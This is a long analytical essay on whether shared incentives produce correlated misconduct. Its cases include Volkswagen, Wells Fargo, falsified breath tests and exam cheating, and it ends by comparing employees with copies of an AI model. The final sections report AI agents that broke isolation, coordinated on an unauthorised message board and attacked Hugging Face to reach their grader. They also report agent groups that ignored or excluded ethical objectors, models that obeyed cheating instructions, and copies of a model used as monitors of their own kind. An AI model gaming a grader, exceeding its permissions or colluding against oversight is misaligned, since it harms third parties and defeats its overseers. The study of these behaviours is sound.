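Suppose that a company builds N cars and that each design decision applies to M of them. If each decision is dishonest with probability p, independently of the others, the expected number of cheating cars is Np, however many cars share a decision. The standard deviation is

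√M × √[Np(1 − p)]

Copying therefore multiplies the standard deviation by √M. The table shows the effect for 600,000 cars when p is 1%.

| Separate decisions | Cars per decision | Expected cheating cars | Standard deviation | Chance of no cheating cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600,000 | 1 | 6,000 | 77 | practically zero |
| 60 | 10,000 | 6,000 | about 7,700 | 55% |
| 1 | 600,000 | 6,000 | about 59,700 | 99% |

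In the last row, the correlation r between any two cars is 1, as it would be for a fault shared by every copy of an AI model. A company in this position will nearly always look honest, but because its cars share one design, half a million clean cars are evidence of only one honest decision.

A rough comparison with Wells Fargo shows how much copying the software mattered at Volkswagen. Nine million cars divided by 110 people is about 80,000 cars each. The 1.9 million suspect accounts PwC identified at Wells Fargo come to about 360 for each of the 5,300 employees dismissed. Both figures are too high because neither company caught everyone, but the gap is much too large to be explained by the people they missed.

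Copying also means that one senior person's refusal can achieve more. Volkswagen's head of engine development could have prevented the whole fraud by refusing, although the honesty of thousands of assembly workers had no effect on it. At Wells Fargo, one clerk's refusal made little difference.

Diversity can still help if the people who differ have a veto. If three people must all approve a design, and each independently has a 50% chance of rejecting a dishonest one, a dishonest design gets through 12.5% of the time. Volkswagen had people who would have rejected the device, but they could only ask their superiors to do so. A small department with the power to withhold certification and no stake in the project's success would probably have protected the company better than a more varied workforce.

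This case tests the diversity claim less directly than Wells Fargo does, because Volkswagen accepted that its employees had acted at least partly for its benefit. The company might well have gained if the secret had been kept. Instead, its main American settlements came to about $20 billion, or some $34,000 for each car, and Euronews puts the worldwide cost at more than €33 billion. Losses this large are hard to reconcile with the third premise, that the sum of departures stays small, unless one counts only departures that were bad for the company from the start.

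### Whether other carmakers cheated independently

Volkswagen's rivals faced the same emissions limits and the same published test. If several of them cheated without learning from each other, a common cause would explain the cheating better than anything peculiar to Volkswagen.

American regulators had brought a similar case in 1998, when seven makers of truck engines, including Caterpillar, Cummins and Volvo, settled charges that about 1.3 million engines had software that let nitrogen oxides rise during steady highway driving. After the Volkswagen scandal, the EPA accused Fiat Chrysler of using defeat devices in about 104,000 diesel Jeeps and pickup trucks, and the company's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2022. Daimler, which made Mercedes cars, agreed in 2020 to pay about $1.5 billion over some 250,000 vehicles, and Cummins agreed in 2023 to pay a $1.675 billion penalty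 over pickup engines. Neither company admitted wrongdoing, so their settlements are weaker evidence than a guilty plea.

These cases show fairly clearly that the problem was wider than Volkswagen, but they don't show that each company came up with cheating on its own. Bosch, a German supplier, made engine control units for Volkswagen, Fiat Chrysler and Daimler. Engineers from different carmakers also met with each other. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the agreement. The three companies had discussed the size of the urea tanks, which Audi had wanted to keep small. The Commission did not find that they had agreed to cheat on tests, but firms that discuss such details are not independent in the sense the second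 premise requires.

Much of what carmakers did was also less clearly illegal. When the German government tested more than 50 diesel models after the scandal, it found that many cleaned their exhaust less thoroughly when the air was colder than in the official test. Manufacturers said this protected the engine, which can be a lawful reason. The shared test seems to have pushed most of the industry towards cars that did well in the laboratory and worse on the road, while a smaller number of companies installed software whose main purpose was to deceive.

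Some companies responded differently to the same constraint. Mazda, for example, announced a diesel car for the American market and then repeatedly postponed it because it could not yet meet both the emissions rules and its own performance goals. Volkswagen's supervisors had faced much the same choice in 2006. Of the handful of companies that sold diesel passenger vehicles in the United States in those years, at least three settled allegations of using defeat devices. That is a high proportion, but regulators looked much harder at diesel cars after 2015, and there were too few companies to estimate a reliable rate.

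## How often the same incentive produces the same misconduct elsewhere

Wells Fargo and Volkswagen became famous because their misconduct was so extensive, so they cannot show how often a shared incentive leads to widespread misconduct. Suppose that 100 organisations set hard targets and another 100 do not, and that misconduct becomes widespread at ten of those with targets and five of those without. If newspapers report only the 15 scandals, readers will learn that two-thirds of them happened under hard targets, but not that 90% of the organisations with hard targets had no scandal, or that the targets raised the risk by only five percentage points.

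Newspapers also miss scandals that nobody has uncovered. If investigators caught two banks out of a thousand, the public record would look the same whether hard targets had led to misconduct at only those two or at 200. Better evidence comes from other organisations with similar incentives, especially where someone checked all of them and not only those already under suspicion.

### Breath tests that never took place

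Police forces in Ireland, the Australian state of Victoria and New Zealand have all discovered that officers reported roadside breath tests they had not carried out. The forces wanted large numbers of tests because visible testing deters drunk driving. A false record of a sober driver is easy to create and hard to detect, since there is no driver to complain and no court case to expose it.

In Ireland, an inspector authorises each breath-test checkpoint in advance, and the officers who run it phone the results in to a call centre. O'Sullivan (2017), in *M.A.T./M.I.T. Checkpoint Examination*, an internal police inquiry, compared the 3,498,400 tests that officers reported between June 2009 and April 2017 with the 2,040,179 that their breathalysers recorded. The reported total was 71% higher than the breathalyser count. Crowe Horwath's *Review of Matters Related to Mandatory Intoxicant Testing*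 (2017), commissioned by the force's oversight body, estimated that the gap was probably about 400,000 tests larger, because the breathalyser count included tests done away from checkpoints.

Much of this gap may not be misconduct. O'Sullivan's team listened to 89 calls, and in about a quarter of them officers were openly guessing. Call-takers sometimes recorded every stopped car as a breath test. After the discrepancy became public, one officer kept the used mouthpieces from a checkpoint, guessed about 20 tests, and then counted 13. That honest guess was 54% too high, not far below the national error.

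Officers deliberately falsified some of the figures, though. Those at a busy station told Crowe Horwath that they might run one of three authorised checkpoints and invent figures for the other two. O'Sullivan's team randomly sampled 2,136 checkpoints and judged that about 6% had inflated figures, because the officers present could not have done that many tests in the time. Across the force, that implies between 106,000 and 319,000 excess tests, or roughly 7–22% of the gap. The method cannot detect an invented checkpoint with a believable number of tests, so it probably understates deliberate falsification.

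Officers reported too many tests in all 28 of the force's divisions, so even the careless errors did not cancel out. If each division had been equally likely to report too many or too few, the chance of all 28 reporting too many would have been about one in 270 million. Something pushed officers' errors in the same direction, which is evidence against the first premise of the diversity claim.

The most likely cause is pressure to report checkpoints. Supervisors expected officers to run every scheduled checkpoint, sometimes three or four in a shift, and to explain any they missed. Divisions also competed to avoid the bottom of the rankings. Senior officers told Crowe Horwath that they had set no targets, but some of their published plans contained targets. Part of the pressure came from a misunderstanding. One senior officer scheduled ten checkpoints hoping that three would happen, while officers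 on patrol treated the schedule as mandatory.

Crowe Horwath heard that sergeants sometimes suggested inflating the numbers, so some of the misconduct was coordinated, at least locally. Neither inquiry estimated how many officers took part. O'Sullivan found nothing that merited a criminal investigation and referred 2,131 suspicious checkpoints to regional commanders.

The case in Victoria began in September 2017 with an anonymous complaint to the public body that helped to fund the breath tests. The Australian broadcaster SBS reports that officers were blowing into the devices themselves or putting a finger over them. Analysts searched 17.7 million tests for runs of ten or more taken no more than 30 seconds apart, and found 258,509 tests in such runs, or 1.5% of the total. An inquiry led by a former head of the force concluded that this pattern did not prove falsification and that the true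 number of falsified tests might be much lower (Comrie, 2018, *Taskforce Deliver 2018*). But it also found that falsification was widespread and occurred in every region.

Comrie mainly blamed numerical targets that many officers thought meaningless and impossible to meet. In April 2017 the force decided to raise the annual number of tests from 3.2 million to 4.5 million, simply because Victoria had about that many licensed drivers. This increase cannot have started the practice, since the suspect tests go back to 2012. The Bendigo Advertiser reports that the force admonished six officers over false records after an investigation in 1996, but treated the matter as isolated.

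The targets also distorted real tests. The state budget assumed that 99.5% of drivers would be under the limit, so catching too many drunk drivers counted as poor performance. The state's anti-corruption commission, IBAC, reported that junior officers came under pressure to test people who were probably sober instead of looking for impaired drivers. The salesperson in Baker's model behaves similarly, doing more of whatever raises the count, whether or not it is useful.

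Contagion probably kept the practice going in Victoria, because experienced officers commonly taught it to new recruits. Comrie also found that some officers neither took part nor knew about it, but did not estimate how many. Officers who knew about it saw barriers to raising concerns. The state's chief prosecutor advised that faking a test was not a crime, and the force opened only four individual investigations. IBAC says these concerned aggravating circumstances such as bullying and abuse of seniority.

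RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reports that the country's police discovered the problem themselves when a new mapping feature showed one officer recording 11 breath tests in five minutes along 3.5 kilometres, with no traffic stop on file. The police then searched for tests recorded less than 90 seconds apart at locations that implied the officer was travelling faster than 20 kilometres an hour. They found over 30,000, recorded by about 130 staff, an average of roughly 230 each. More than 80% of these staff worked in road policing.

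The country has roughly 10,000 police officers, so about 1% came under investigation, though the share must be much higher among those who regularly test drivers. An independent review later counted 42,678 irregular tests. Sherwood reports in *Police won't investigate more 'irregular' breath tests* that the police decided it would be impractical to trace who had recorded the additional 12,000, so more officers may have been involved than were investigated.

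In New Zealand, too, the number of tests mattered for funding. New Zealand Police's *Proactive Release of Breath Screening Test issue information* says 3.3 million tests were expected in the first two years of a road-safety programme, and the transport agency withheld $12 million until it was satisfied that the police had met their targets. RNZ's *'There was no pressure'* (2025) reports that the police denied any pressure on staff. They found serious misconduct in some cases, but nothing they considered criminal. A think tank's opinion piece, the New Zealand Initiative's *Fake breath tests are bad. The police response is worse*, predicted that formal warnings would be the usual penalty.

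| Force | Tests recorded | Suspect tests | Officers identified | What exposed them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, 2009–2017 | 3.5 million | 1.46 million, including honest errors | not stated | comparison with device counters |
| Victoria, 2012–2017 | 17.7 million | 258,509, probably too many | not stated | anonymous complaint |
| New Zealand, from July 2024 | 4.6 million | over 30,000, later 42,678 | about 130 | police mapping software |

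The totals in the table are not comparable, because the Irish figure covers every kind of error and the other two cover only particular suspicious patterns. The officers' methods also differed. Irish officers phoned in invented numbers, Victorian officers tested themselves, and some New Zealand officers apparently recorded tests from moving cars. If officers in one country had copied those in another, their methods would probably have been more alike, so a common cause better explains why the forces had similar misconduct.

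Nobody seems to have audited every police force that sets such targets, so these three cases don't show how often the targets lead to falsification. O'Sullivan mentions a similar 2007 inquiry in Queensland, Australia, which confirmed some falsification but did not measure how much there was. The inquiry's report never became public, which suggests that other cases may also have gone unnoticed.

### Altered answers in Atlanta and shared answers at audit firms

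Educators in Atlanta cheated on the state's 2009 tests, including by changing pupils' answers. The state investigation concluded that 178 teachers and principals had cheated, 82 of whom confessed, according to a summary from the Office of Governor Nathan Deal (2011). The investigators found cheating in 44 of the 56 schools they examined and organised misconduct going back to 2001, according to an excerpt from their report in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

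The 44 Atlanta schools are 79% of those examined, but this share can't be generalized to all schools, because the investigators concentrated on schools where an analysis of erasures on answer sheets had raised suspicion. Jacob and Levitt, who did not start from suspected schools, estimated that cheating occurred in only 4–5% of Chicago classrooms a year. Even in the 44 Atlanta schools, the investigators named only about four educators per school. Most of the staff may have taken no part, although many of them probably had no access to the answer sheets.

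Common Dreams (2011) reports that the investigators blamed unreasonable yearly targets, which the district enforced through fear. One teacher told them she cheated because she feared retaliation. The cheating seems to have been more coordinated than the false breath tests. Courthouse News Service describes a scheme directed from the central office, in which administrators offered money to encourage cheating and punished employees who refused.

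In their overview, the investigators concluded only that the superintendent and her senior staff knew or should have known about the cheating, which does not show that they ordered it. The 38 principals the investigators held responsible include some who may only have failed to notice the cheating. Prosecutors charged 35 people in 2013, and a jury convicted 11 of racketeering in 2015.

The Atlanta case also gives reason to doubt the fourth premise, that colleagues get in the way of misconduct. Refusals should weaken a coordinated scheme, which needs people to cooperate, but a principal who can punish a teacher for refusing can make cooperation the safer choice.

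Staff at large audit firms have similarly cheated on exams, although they needed to pass a test rather than meet a quota. In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined Ernst & Young $100 million after finding that 49 of its auditors had sent or received answers to ethics exams for accountants, and that hundreds of other employees had cheated on training courses. KPMG's American firm had paid $50 million in 2019 to settle a case that included cheating on internal tests. In 2024 KPMG's Dutch firm paid $25 million after hundreds of staff shared answers.

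Sharing answers takes at least two people, so this misconduct was coordinated, but in small groups. Those who cheated were a small minority of Ernst & Young's tens of thousands of American employees, but the Commission found that many who had not cheated knew about it and failed to report it. Dishonesty can evidently remain uncommon in an organisation even when colleagues do little to stop it.

### Other American banks after Wells Fargo

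The best evidence that the same incentive does not always produce the same misconduct comes from a review of Wells Fargo's competitors. After the 2016 settlements, the OCC examined sales practices at more than 40 large and midsize banks. American Banker's *Banks took wide-ranging actions to head off more sales abuses* reports that examiners looked at incentive pay and sales quotas as well as unauthorised accounts. Joseph Otting, then head of the OCC, told Congress in June 2018 that there had been isolated cases but no systemic problem.

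According to The Hill's *Bank regulator*, the review covered about 500 million accounts and found problems with roughly 20,000, fewer than half of which were unauthorised. RegReport's *Otting* (2018) puts the unauthorised share at under 20%. By either figure, the review found fewer than 10,000 unauthorised accounts across all these banks. By contrast, American Banker reports about 3.5 million potentially unauthorised accounts at Wells Fargo alone, from a review that went back to 2009.

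These numbers exaggerate the difference. PwC's count for Wells Fargo included doubtful cases, and the OCC has not published enough about its review to show what standard it applied. The OCC also had a reason to prefer a reassuring answer, since it had supervised Wells Fargo throughout the scandal. A column in the Los Angeles Times (2018) accused Otting, a former bank chief executive, of protecting the industry. It noted that the review had produced 252 formal demands for improvement and identified five industry-wide issues, but that the OCC would not name the banks. According to another Los Angeles Times article (2018), Otting had said a few days earlier that 250 was a small number compared with the roughly 4,000 such matters the agency was tracking.

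The other banks probably had much less of this misconduct than Wells Fargo. If one of them had had 3.5 million suspect accounts, the examiners would have missed more than 99% of them. An oversight that large is possible, since Wells Fargo's own searches found only about 2.4% of the accounts that PwC later flagged for simulated funding. But the examiners had just seen what happened at Wells Fargo, so they knew what to look for.

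This is good evidence that large banks do not usually end up like Wells Fargo. It is weaker evidence about the effect of sales targets, because the OCC did not publish how demanding the other banks' targets were. American Banker's *Credit cards draw regulators’ focus in review of unauthorized accounts* notes that the agency's summary linked bad behaviour to pay plans based on sales targets. Some banks changed their pay formulas, so they had probably used such incentives in some form. Their staff may have resisted the same incentive that Wells Fargo's staff faced, or their incentive may have been much weaker.

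### Why similar targets had different results

Organisations differ in whether staff could meet their targets honestly. Wells Fargo's leaders expected half of the regions to miss their goals, and the inquiries in Victoria and Atlanta both criticised unrealistic targets. New Zealand fits this pattern less well. Indian Weekender's *100s Of Cops Probed For Fake Breath Tests* reports that the first audit covered 4.6 million tests from July 2024 onwards, so in less than a year and a half the force had recorded far more than 3.3 million and did not need the false tests to reach that number. Individual officers may still have been behind on what their own supervisors expected.

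The Irish divisions offer a better comparison, because they belonged to one force and used the same devices and computer system.

| Division | Checkpoints reported per officer, 2009–2017 | Excess of reported over counted tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tipperary | 190 | 385% |
| Carlow–Kilkenny | 89 | 158% |
| Cork North | 224 | 45% |
| Wexford | 69 | 18% |
| Kerry | 64 | 9% |

Officers in Cork North reported more checkpoints each than those in Tipperary but exaggerated their tests far less, so a heavy schedule alone does not explain the differences. The comparison is imperfect because some reported checkpoints may never have happened. The number of supervisors does not explain the differences either. Wexford went from 43 sergeants in 2010 to 36 in 2016, while Carlow–Kilkenny had more at the end of that period than at the start. Crowe Horwath visited every division and found no convincing reason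 for the variation. Chance and local habit may account for much of it, as in Granovetter's model, where similar groups can behave very differently.

O'Sullivan noted that Wexford's traffic sergeant kept stricter control of the breathalysers. This is one example, but it fits other evidence that independent records matter. In Northern Ireland, the device stores each test and the police download the data, so officers have no total to report. O'Sullivan also mentions a police force elsewhere that recorded noticeably fewer tests when it switched to breathalysers that made officers more accountable. The most likely explanation is that some of the earlier tests were false, although O'Sullivan does not give the figures.

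One weakness of the comparison with Northern Ireland is that its police set no target for breath tests. Neither did the Scottish police or the Essex force in England, which O'Sullivan's team also visited. Officers in these forces had no reason to invent tests and not much opportunity, so the comparison cannot show whether motive or opportunity matters more. The Victorian police believed that close supervision had prevented falsification on their "booze buses", the large mobile testing stations. But Comrie later found that supervision was especially poor in the section responsible for drug and alcohol testing, which makes this doubtful.

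Employees do not seem to need the threat of a severe penalty to falsify figures. Crowe Horwath found no sign that Irish officers gained overtime or promotion from false figures, and Comrie found no personal benefit to officers in Victoria. Some Irish officers preferred entering a false number to explaining why a checkpoint had not happened. In the threshold model, a small gain is enough if the act causes little guilt, and officers who saw no use in counting sober drivers probably felt little guilt about inventing some. Forging a customer's signature or changing a child's answers is harder to excuse, and employees who did so at Wells Fargo and in Atlanta were often afraid of losing their jobs.

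Misconduct is difficult to predict from the size of a reward or threat alone. An employer that puts little pressure on staff may still receive thousands of false reports if nobody checks the reports and staff consider them pointless.

### How much fraud stays hidden

To calculate how often a given incentive produces widespread misconduct, researchers would need to count all organisations with that incentive, including those whose misconduct nobody has discovered. No such count exists for employees in general. The nearest substitute is an estimate for large American public companies. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) concludes that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times.

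After Arthur Andersen collapsed, its former clients came under closer scrutiny. Dyck and colleagues compared the fraud detected at these companies with the fraud detected at others. If the former clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, the difference shows how much fraud normally stays hidden. Parsons and colleagues also used the collapse to check their ranking of cities.

Let F be the true share of companies committing fraud, q the chance of detecting a fraud in normal times, and s the chance of detecting one at a former Andersen client. The detected shares are then

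other companies: q × F

former Andersen clients: s × F

Dividing the rate of detected fraud at other companies by the rate at Andersen's former clients gives q/s, because F cancels out. Suppose investigators detect fraud at 3% of other companies and 9% of Andersen's former clients. If the closer scrutiny exposed every fraud (s = 1), the true rate is 9% and normal detection catches a third of frauds. If it exposed only 80%, the true rate is about 11% and normal detection catches about 27%. Assuming s = 1 therefore gives a minimum estimate of hidden fraud, provided the two groups of companies were equally honest. If Andersen had attracted or tolerated unusually dishonest clients, the estimate would be too high.

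Dyck and colleagues estimate that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. The result depends somewhat on the method. An earlier version, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014), estimated that one company in seven was committing fraud and that one fraud in four came to light. Under either version, counting only known cases would give a rate three or four times too low.

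Most large American companies pay their executives partly in shares, so many executives have the same reason to inflate their company's share price. According to the 2023 estimate, about nine in ten companies still commit no securities fraud in a given year. This suggests that even a strong incentive usually doesn't corrupt an organisation's leaders, although the share of companies that commit fraud at some point over a decade must be higher than 10%.

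The estimate does not directly apply to misconduct by large numbers of staff. A few executives can misstate a company's earnings without most employees knowing, whereas thousands of clerks who forge accounts leave many witnesses and victims. The misconduct at Wells Fargo still lasted at least fourteen years, although one would expect outsiders to discover such widespread forgery sooner.

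## Whether copies of one AI model are more alike than employees

Thousands of employees who face the same target can break the same rule, so the comparison with AI depends on how much worse copies would be. A company can run many copies of one language model at once, each as an AI agent with a goal, a set of tools and permission to act in several steps. Because they share the same training, ten thousand of these agents have more in common than any ten thousand employees, but they do not necessarily behave more alike. No study seems to measure correlated misconduct among people and among copies in the same way.

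### Why copies might fail together

Evan Hubinger set out the argument in 2020. Training an advanced model costs far more than running it, so its owner will probably run many copies instead of training a new model for each job. Other organisations will buy access to the model or imitate the method that produced it, because a failed training run is expensive. Developers will also use the model to help build its successors. If the original model has a harmful disposition, most of the systems in use will have it too.

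Hubinger expected such systems to cooperate easily. If they were hiding a harmful aim, they could all wait for the best moment to act on it, and no early offender would give the others away. A critic objected that developers train models further on different data for different jobs, which could make the models behave differently. Hubinger thought this extra training would mostly teach a capable model which task to do, without changing its goals.

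The argument also challenges the fourth premise of the diversity claim, that colleagues who do not share a departure obstruct it. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* applies the argument to companies that have several agents check each other's work. If all the agents have the same blind spot, adding more of them does not help, and their agreement looks like confirmation.

### Why one model can act in different ways

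A model's behaviour depends on its prompt (the text that tells it what to do), on the documents and tools it has, and on chance, because the software usually picks each word at random from several likely ones. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists sensitivity to small changes in a prompt's wording among the known weaknesses of AI agents. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) cites evidence that such changes also affect how often a model misbehaves, though the evidence comes from models that researchers had trained on insecure code.

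Because of this randomness, some copies can break a rule while others follow it. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of runs under a certain prompt, and chance decides each run separately. The total number of violations over many runs is then as predictable as it is with independent employees. Now suppose a slightly different prompt raises the rate to 5%, and half of all companies use each version. The correlation r between two runs at the same company is about 0.014, close to the 0.01 assumed for the earlier workforce of 100,000. These rates are invented, but they show that copies need not be more correlated than employees. If every run had the same input and the software always chose the most likely word, r would be close to 1.

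In the model of moral costs, employees who all have the same moral cost either all cheat or all don't, depending on whether the gain is large enough. Copies of an AI model would do the same if every run had the same moral cost. If the cost varied as much between runs as between people, the same share would cheat in both groups. The comparison therefore depends on how much an AI model's moral cost varies between runs.

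A person's refusal would probably last longer than a model's. An employee who refuses to forge a signature today is likely to refuse tomorrow, but a model that refuses in 90% of runs may agree when someone runs it again. In 20 independent runs, at least one will agree about 88% of the time. A dishonest manager would have to approach many employees to get the same chance, and any of them might report the request.

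Misconduct can limit itself even when all the agents are identical. In Pinter's theoretical model, firms give computing capacity to identical AI agents, which divert some of it to an unauthorised task that earns them a score. As they divert more, firms have less use for workers, so wages fall and the remaining useful work becomes more profitable. Because the agents also value profit, this gives them a reason to divert less. But diversion also raises the risk of a disaster that would reduce profits without affecting the score, which gives them a reason to divert more. Depending on which effect is stronger, the economy can settle at a low or high level of diversion. This resembles the earlier model of corrupt officials, but here the limiting effect works only if the agents care about their owners' profits.

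### Shared mistakes on tests

Most measurements of similarity between models use wrong answers, which are easier to count than misconduct. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared different models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since two good models often agree because both are right.

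| Data | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Using several good models therefore provides less variety than it seems to.

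*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a more recent test, found even stronger agreement. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority would be right more than 99% of the time.

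These studies compare different models, so they probably understate how alike copies of one model are. But chance is a poor standard for judging likeness, because a question with one tempting wrong answer will also lead people to the same mistake. Neither study reports how often people who got a question wrong chose the same answer.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 job applicants, and simulated firms that each interviewed the top-rated quarter. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview at any of them. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got no interview. Some were presumably unsuitable, and human recruiters would have agreed about those too.

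Two studies that Kim and colleagues cite come closer to comparing models with people. Wenger and Kenett (2025) found that different models' responses to creative tasks were much more alike than different people's responses. Wu and colleagues (2024) found that the code one model wrote varied less than the code in its training data, and that changing the prompt or the amount of randomness did not solve the problem. This is fairly good evidence that models produce less varied work than people do. It is weak evidence about misconduct, though, because two agents can write very similar code while only one of them cheats.

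### Dishonest instructions and business goals

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis and colleagues (2025) compared how people and models acted on someone else's behalf, for example when reporting die rolls that determined a payment. The models usually obeyed instructions to cheat as much as possible, while only a minority of people did. This suggests that people are better at obstructing coordinated misconduct. It doesn't show how correlated the models' conduct was, because models could obey at a high rate whether their decisions were independent or linked. The study also doesn't cover parallel misconduct, in which nobody gives an order.

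Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested how AI agents behave when they work together towards a business goal. Most of the team work at Anthropic, and they mainly tested that company's models. They compared a single agent with a group of agents built on the same model, each with its own role. Ten of the 12 tasks were to advise businesses, and drew on real enforcement actions by American regulators. The other two were to write software that recommends news articles and software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The team ran each advice task 15 times and each software task 50 times.

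With Claude Opus 4.1, an older model, the groups met the business goals better but scored lower on ethics. For the advice tasks, the ethics score measured how well a proposal followed Anthropic's published principles. For the software, it measured how much misinformation the program recommended or how many sepsis cases it missed. The gaps below are on a 0-to-1 scale.

| Task | Ethics gap with Opus 4.1 | Ethics gap with Opus 4.5 |
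|---|---|---|
| Business advice | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |

Another AI model graded the advice, but human raters who did not know which proposals came from groups also rated the group proposals less ethical, at 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents. Single agents refused the work more often, which explained about a fifth of the gap. However, working in groups doesn't always make agents less ethical. The gap nearly disappeared with the newer Opus 4.5 on two of the three kinds of task, and two OpenAI models showed no general gap, though one of them scored low on ethics both alone and in a group.

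The agents in a group were copies, but they did not all behave alike. Some raised ethical concerns, particularly those whose role covered the whole project, while those with narrow roles, such as searching the web, usually did not. A shorter account by Shen, Zhu and colleagues, with the same title as the study, describes agents that ignored objectors' emails or left the objectors out of later conversations. Different roles can therefore make copies disagree, but, as at Wells Fargo, disagreement does not prevent misconduct if the others can work around the objectors.

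The repeated software runs come closest in this study to measuring many copies under one incentive. In the news task, 30 of the 50 single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines. Of the 50 groups, 37 relied on a language model alone, and almost none included explicit safeguards. Within each set, most runs took the same approach, but not all did. Nobody gave the task to 50 human programmers, who might also have favoured a single design.

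### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The fullest account of their behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, conducted the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and told each to break into a particular piece of software by a specified route. It meant to keep them isolated, but about 1,200 used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of those took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

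Impossible tasks were an important common cause. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into by the specified route, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually received one of these programs. They believed an automated grader would reject a solution by any other route, and they hoped to find information about the grader at Hugging Face. Like many bankers at Wells Fargo, they had a target they could not meet honestly. Some agents responded the same way without contact with each other. The agent that started the main board did not know that others had set up a different one about five hours earlier.

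Contact between agents clearly mattered too. On July 11, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours, after one agent confirmed that a method worked. The rise could have been a cascade, as in Granovetter's model, or hundreds of agents with the same goal could have responded separately to the same news. The agents' written reasoning supports both explanations. Of 100 that joined during the busiest hour, 97 mentioned getting access to the grader or information about it, 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping the others. One agent wrote "task impossible, peers doing it" to justify continuing. An AI model sorted the agents' reasons into these categories, and METR did not have time to check its work in detail.

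Most of the 500 or so agents that used the board but did not join the attack had probably stopped running before it began, rather than refused to join. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined, so fewer than 54 did not. Agents that arrived during the attack also joined quickly. METR describes one agent that called the activity malicious and decided to stay out, and another that continued but limited what it would do. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

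By comparison, Wells Fargo's ethics hotline passed on more than 4,000 reports of suspected sales misconduct in 2013. Some AI agents wrote that they had no way to report anything, but they did not look for one, so the lack of a hotline only partly explains the difference in reporting.

The 90% participation rate cannot fairly be compared with the 30% of students who overstated their results for $2, or the 4–5% of Chicago classrooms with serious cheating, because the agents on the board were already looking for ways to cheat. A better equivalent would be the share of known forgers in a bank branch who adopt a new method of forgery. Participation was low as a share of all the agents launched. OpenAI withheld the exact number launched, but if it was 20,000, about 3.5% joined. That figure does not measure the honesty of the others either, because most of them presumably never found the board.

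About 95% of the attackers were copies of one internal research model, which OpenAI described as highly persistent. The rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol accounts for about 10% of the board users' transcripts in METR's main set but about 5% of the attackers, so its copies may have joined the attack about half as often. This comparison is weak because the two models may have been on the board at different times. In a summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, also gives the 5% as a share of activity, not of agents.

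The agents cooperated less smoothly than one would expect from Hubinger's argument. They understood very short messages from each other, perhaps because they were so alike, and some gave up their own chance of success to gather information for the rest. But they also overwrote each other's work, raised false alarms and confused one another's identities. They did not wait for the best moment or hide their actions from each other.

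Outside intervention mostly ended the attack. Many agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment early on July 12. METR does not know why but thinks an external process probably shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. Interest may also have been fading, since the attack had revealed little about the grader. There is no sign that objections from other agents stopped it.

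The investigation shows the difficulty of using copies of a model to check one another. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. In one case, Sol failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. METR asked another copy to review the case, and that copy suggested that the earlier account may have been too harsh. METR found no specific evidence that Sol had lied, but could not rule it out.

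### People and copies compared on the four causes

Copies of one AI model are probably more exposed than employees to a common cause of misconduct. A company can send an identical prompt to every agent, whereas a sales target reaches employees through managers who enforce it differently, and the employees themselves have different scruples. Shen and colleagues varied the structure of 90 groups of agents and found that structure had little effect on the groups' ethics scores, while the share of agents instructed to ignore ethics had more. But this does not show how agents' response to pressure compares with people's. To find out, researchers would have to offer agents and people the same temptation at several strengths and measure how quickly the share who cheat rises.

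Misconduct can spread faster among copies than among employees, but its spread is easier to prevent. New colleagues with a record of misconduct raised a financial adviser's chance of offending by about 0.6 percentage points over three years, while agents' participation in the Hugging Face attack rose by about 70 points in hours. These figures measure different things, since the advisers had mostly been honest and the agents were already cheating. Separate runs of a model normally share no memory and cannot influence each other unless someone connects them or they find a way to communicate, whereas an employer cannot isolate staff like that. No study has placed one offender among honest copies and one among honest employees and counted how many followed.

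Dismissing a dishonest employee can improve a workforce because people differ in lasting ways, but replacing one copy of a model with another makes no difference beyond random variation between runs. However, an employer can replace every copy at once with a better model. The change from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 nearly closed the ethics gap on two kinds of task, and no hiring policy could do that as quickly. Switching to a worse model would affect the whole workforce just as fast. Selection among models happens mainly when developers and customers choose which to use, and researchers have no equivalent of the disciplinary records that let them follow financial advisers from firm to firm.

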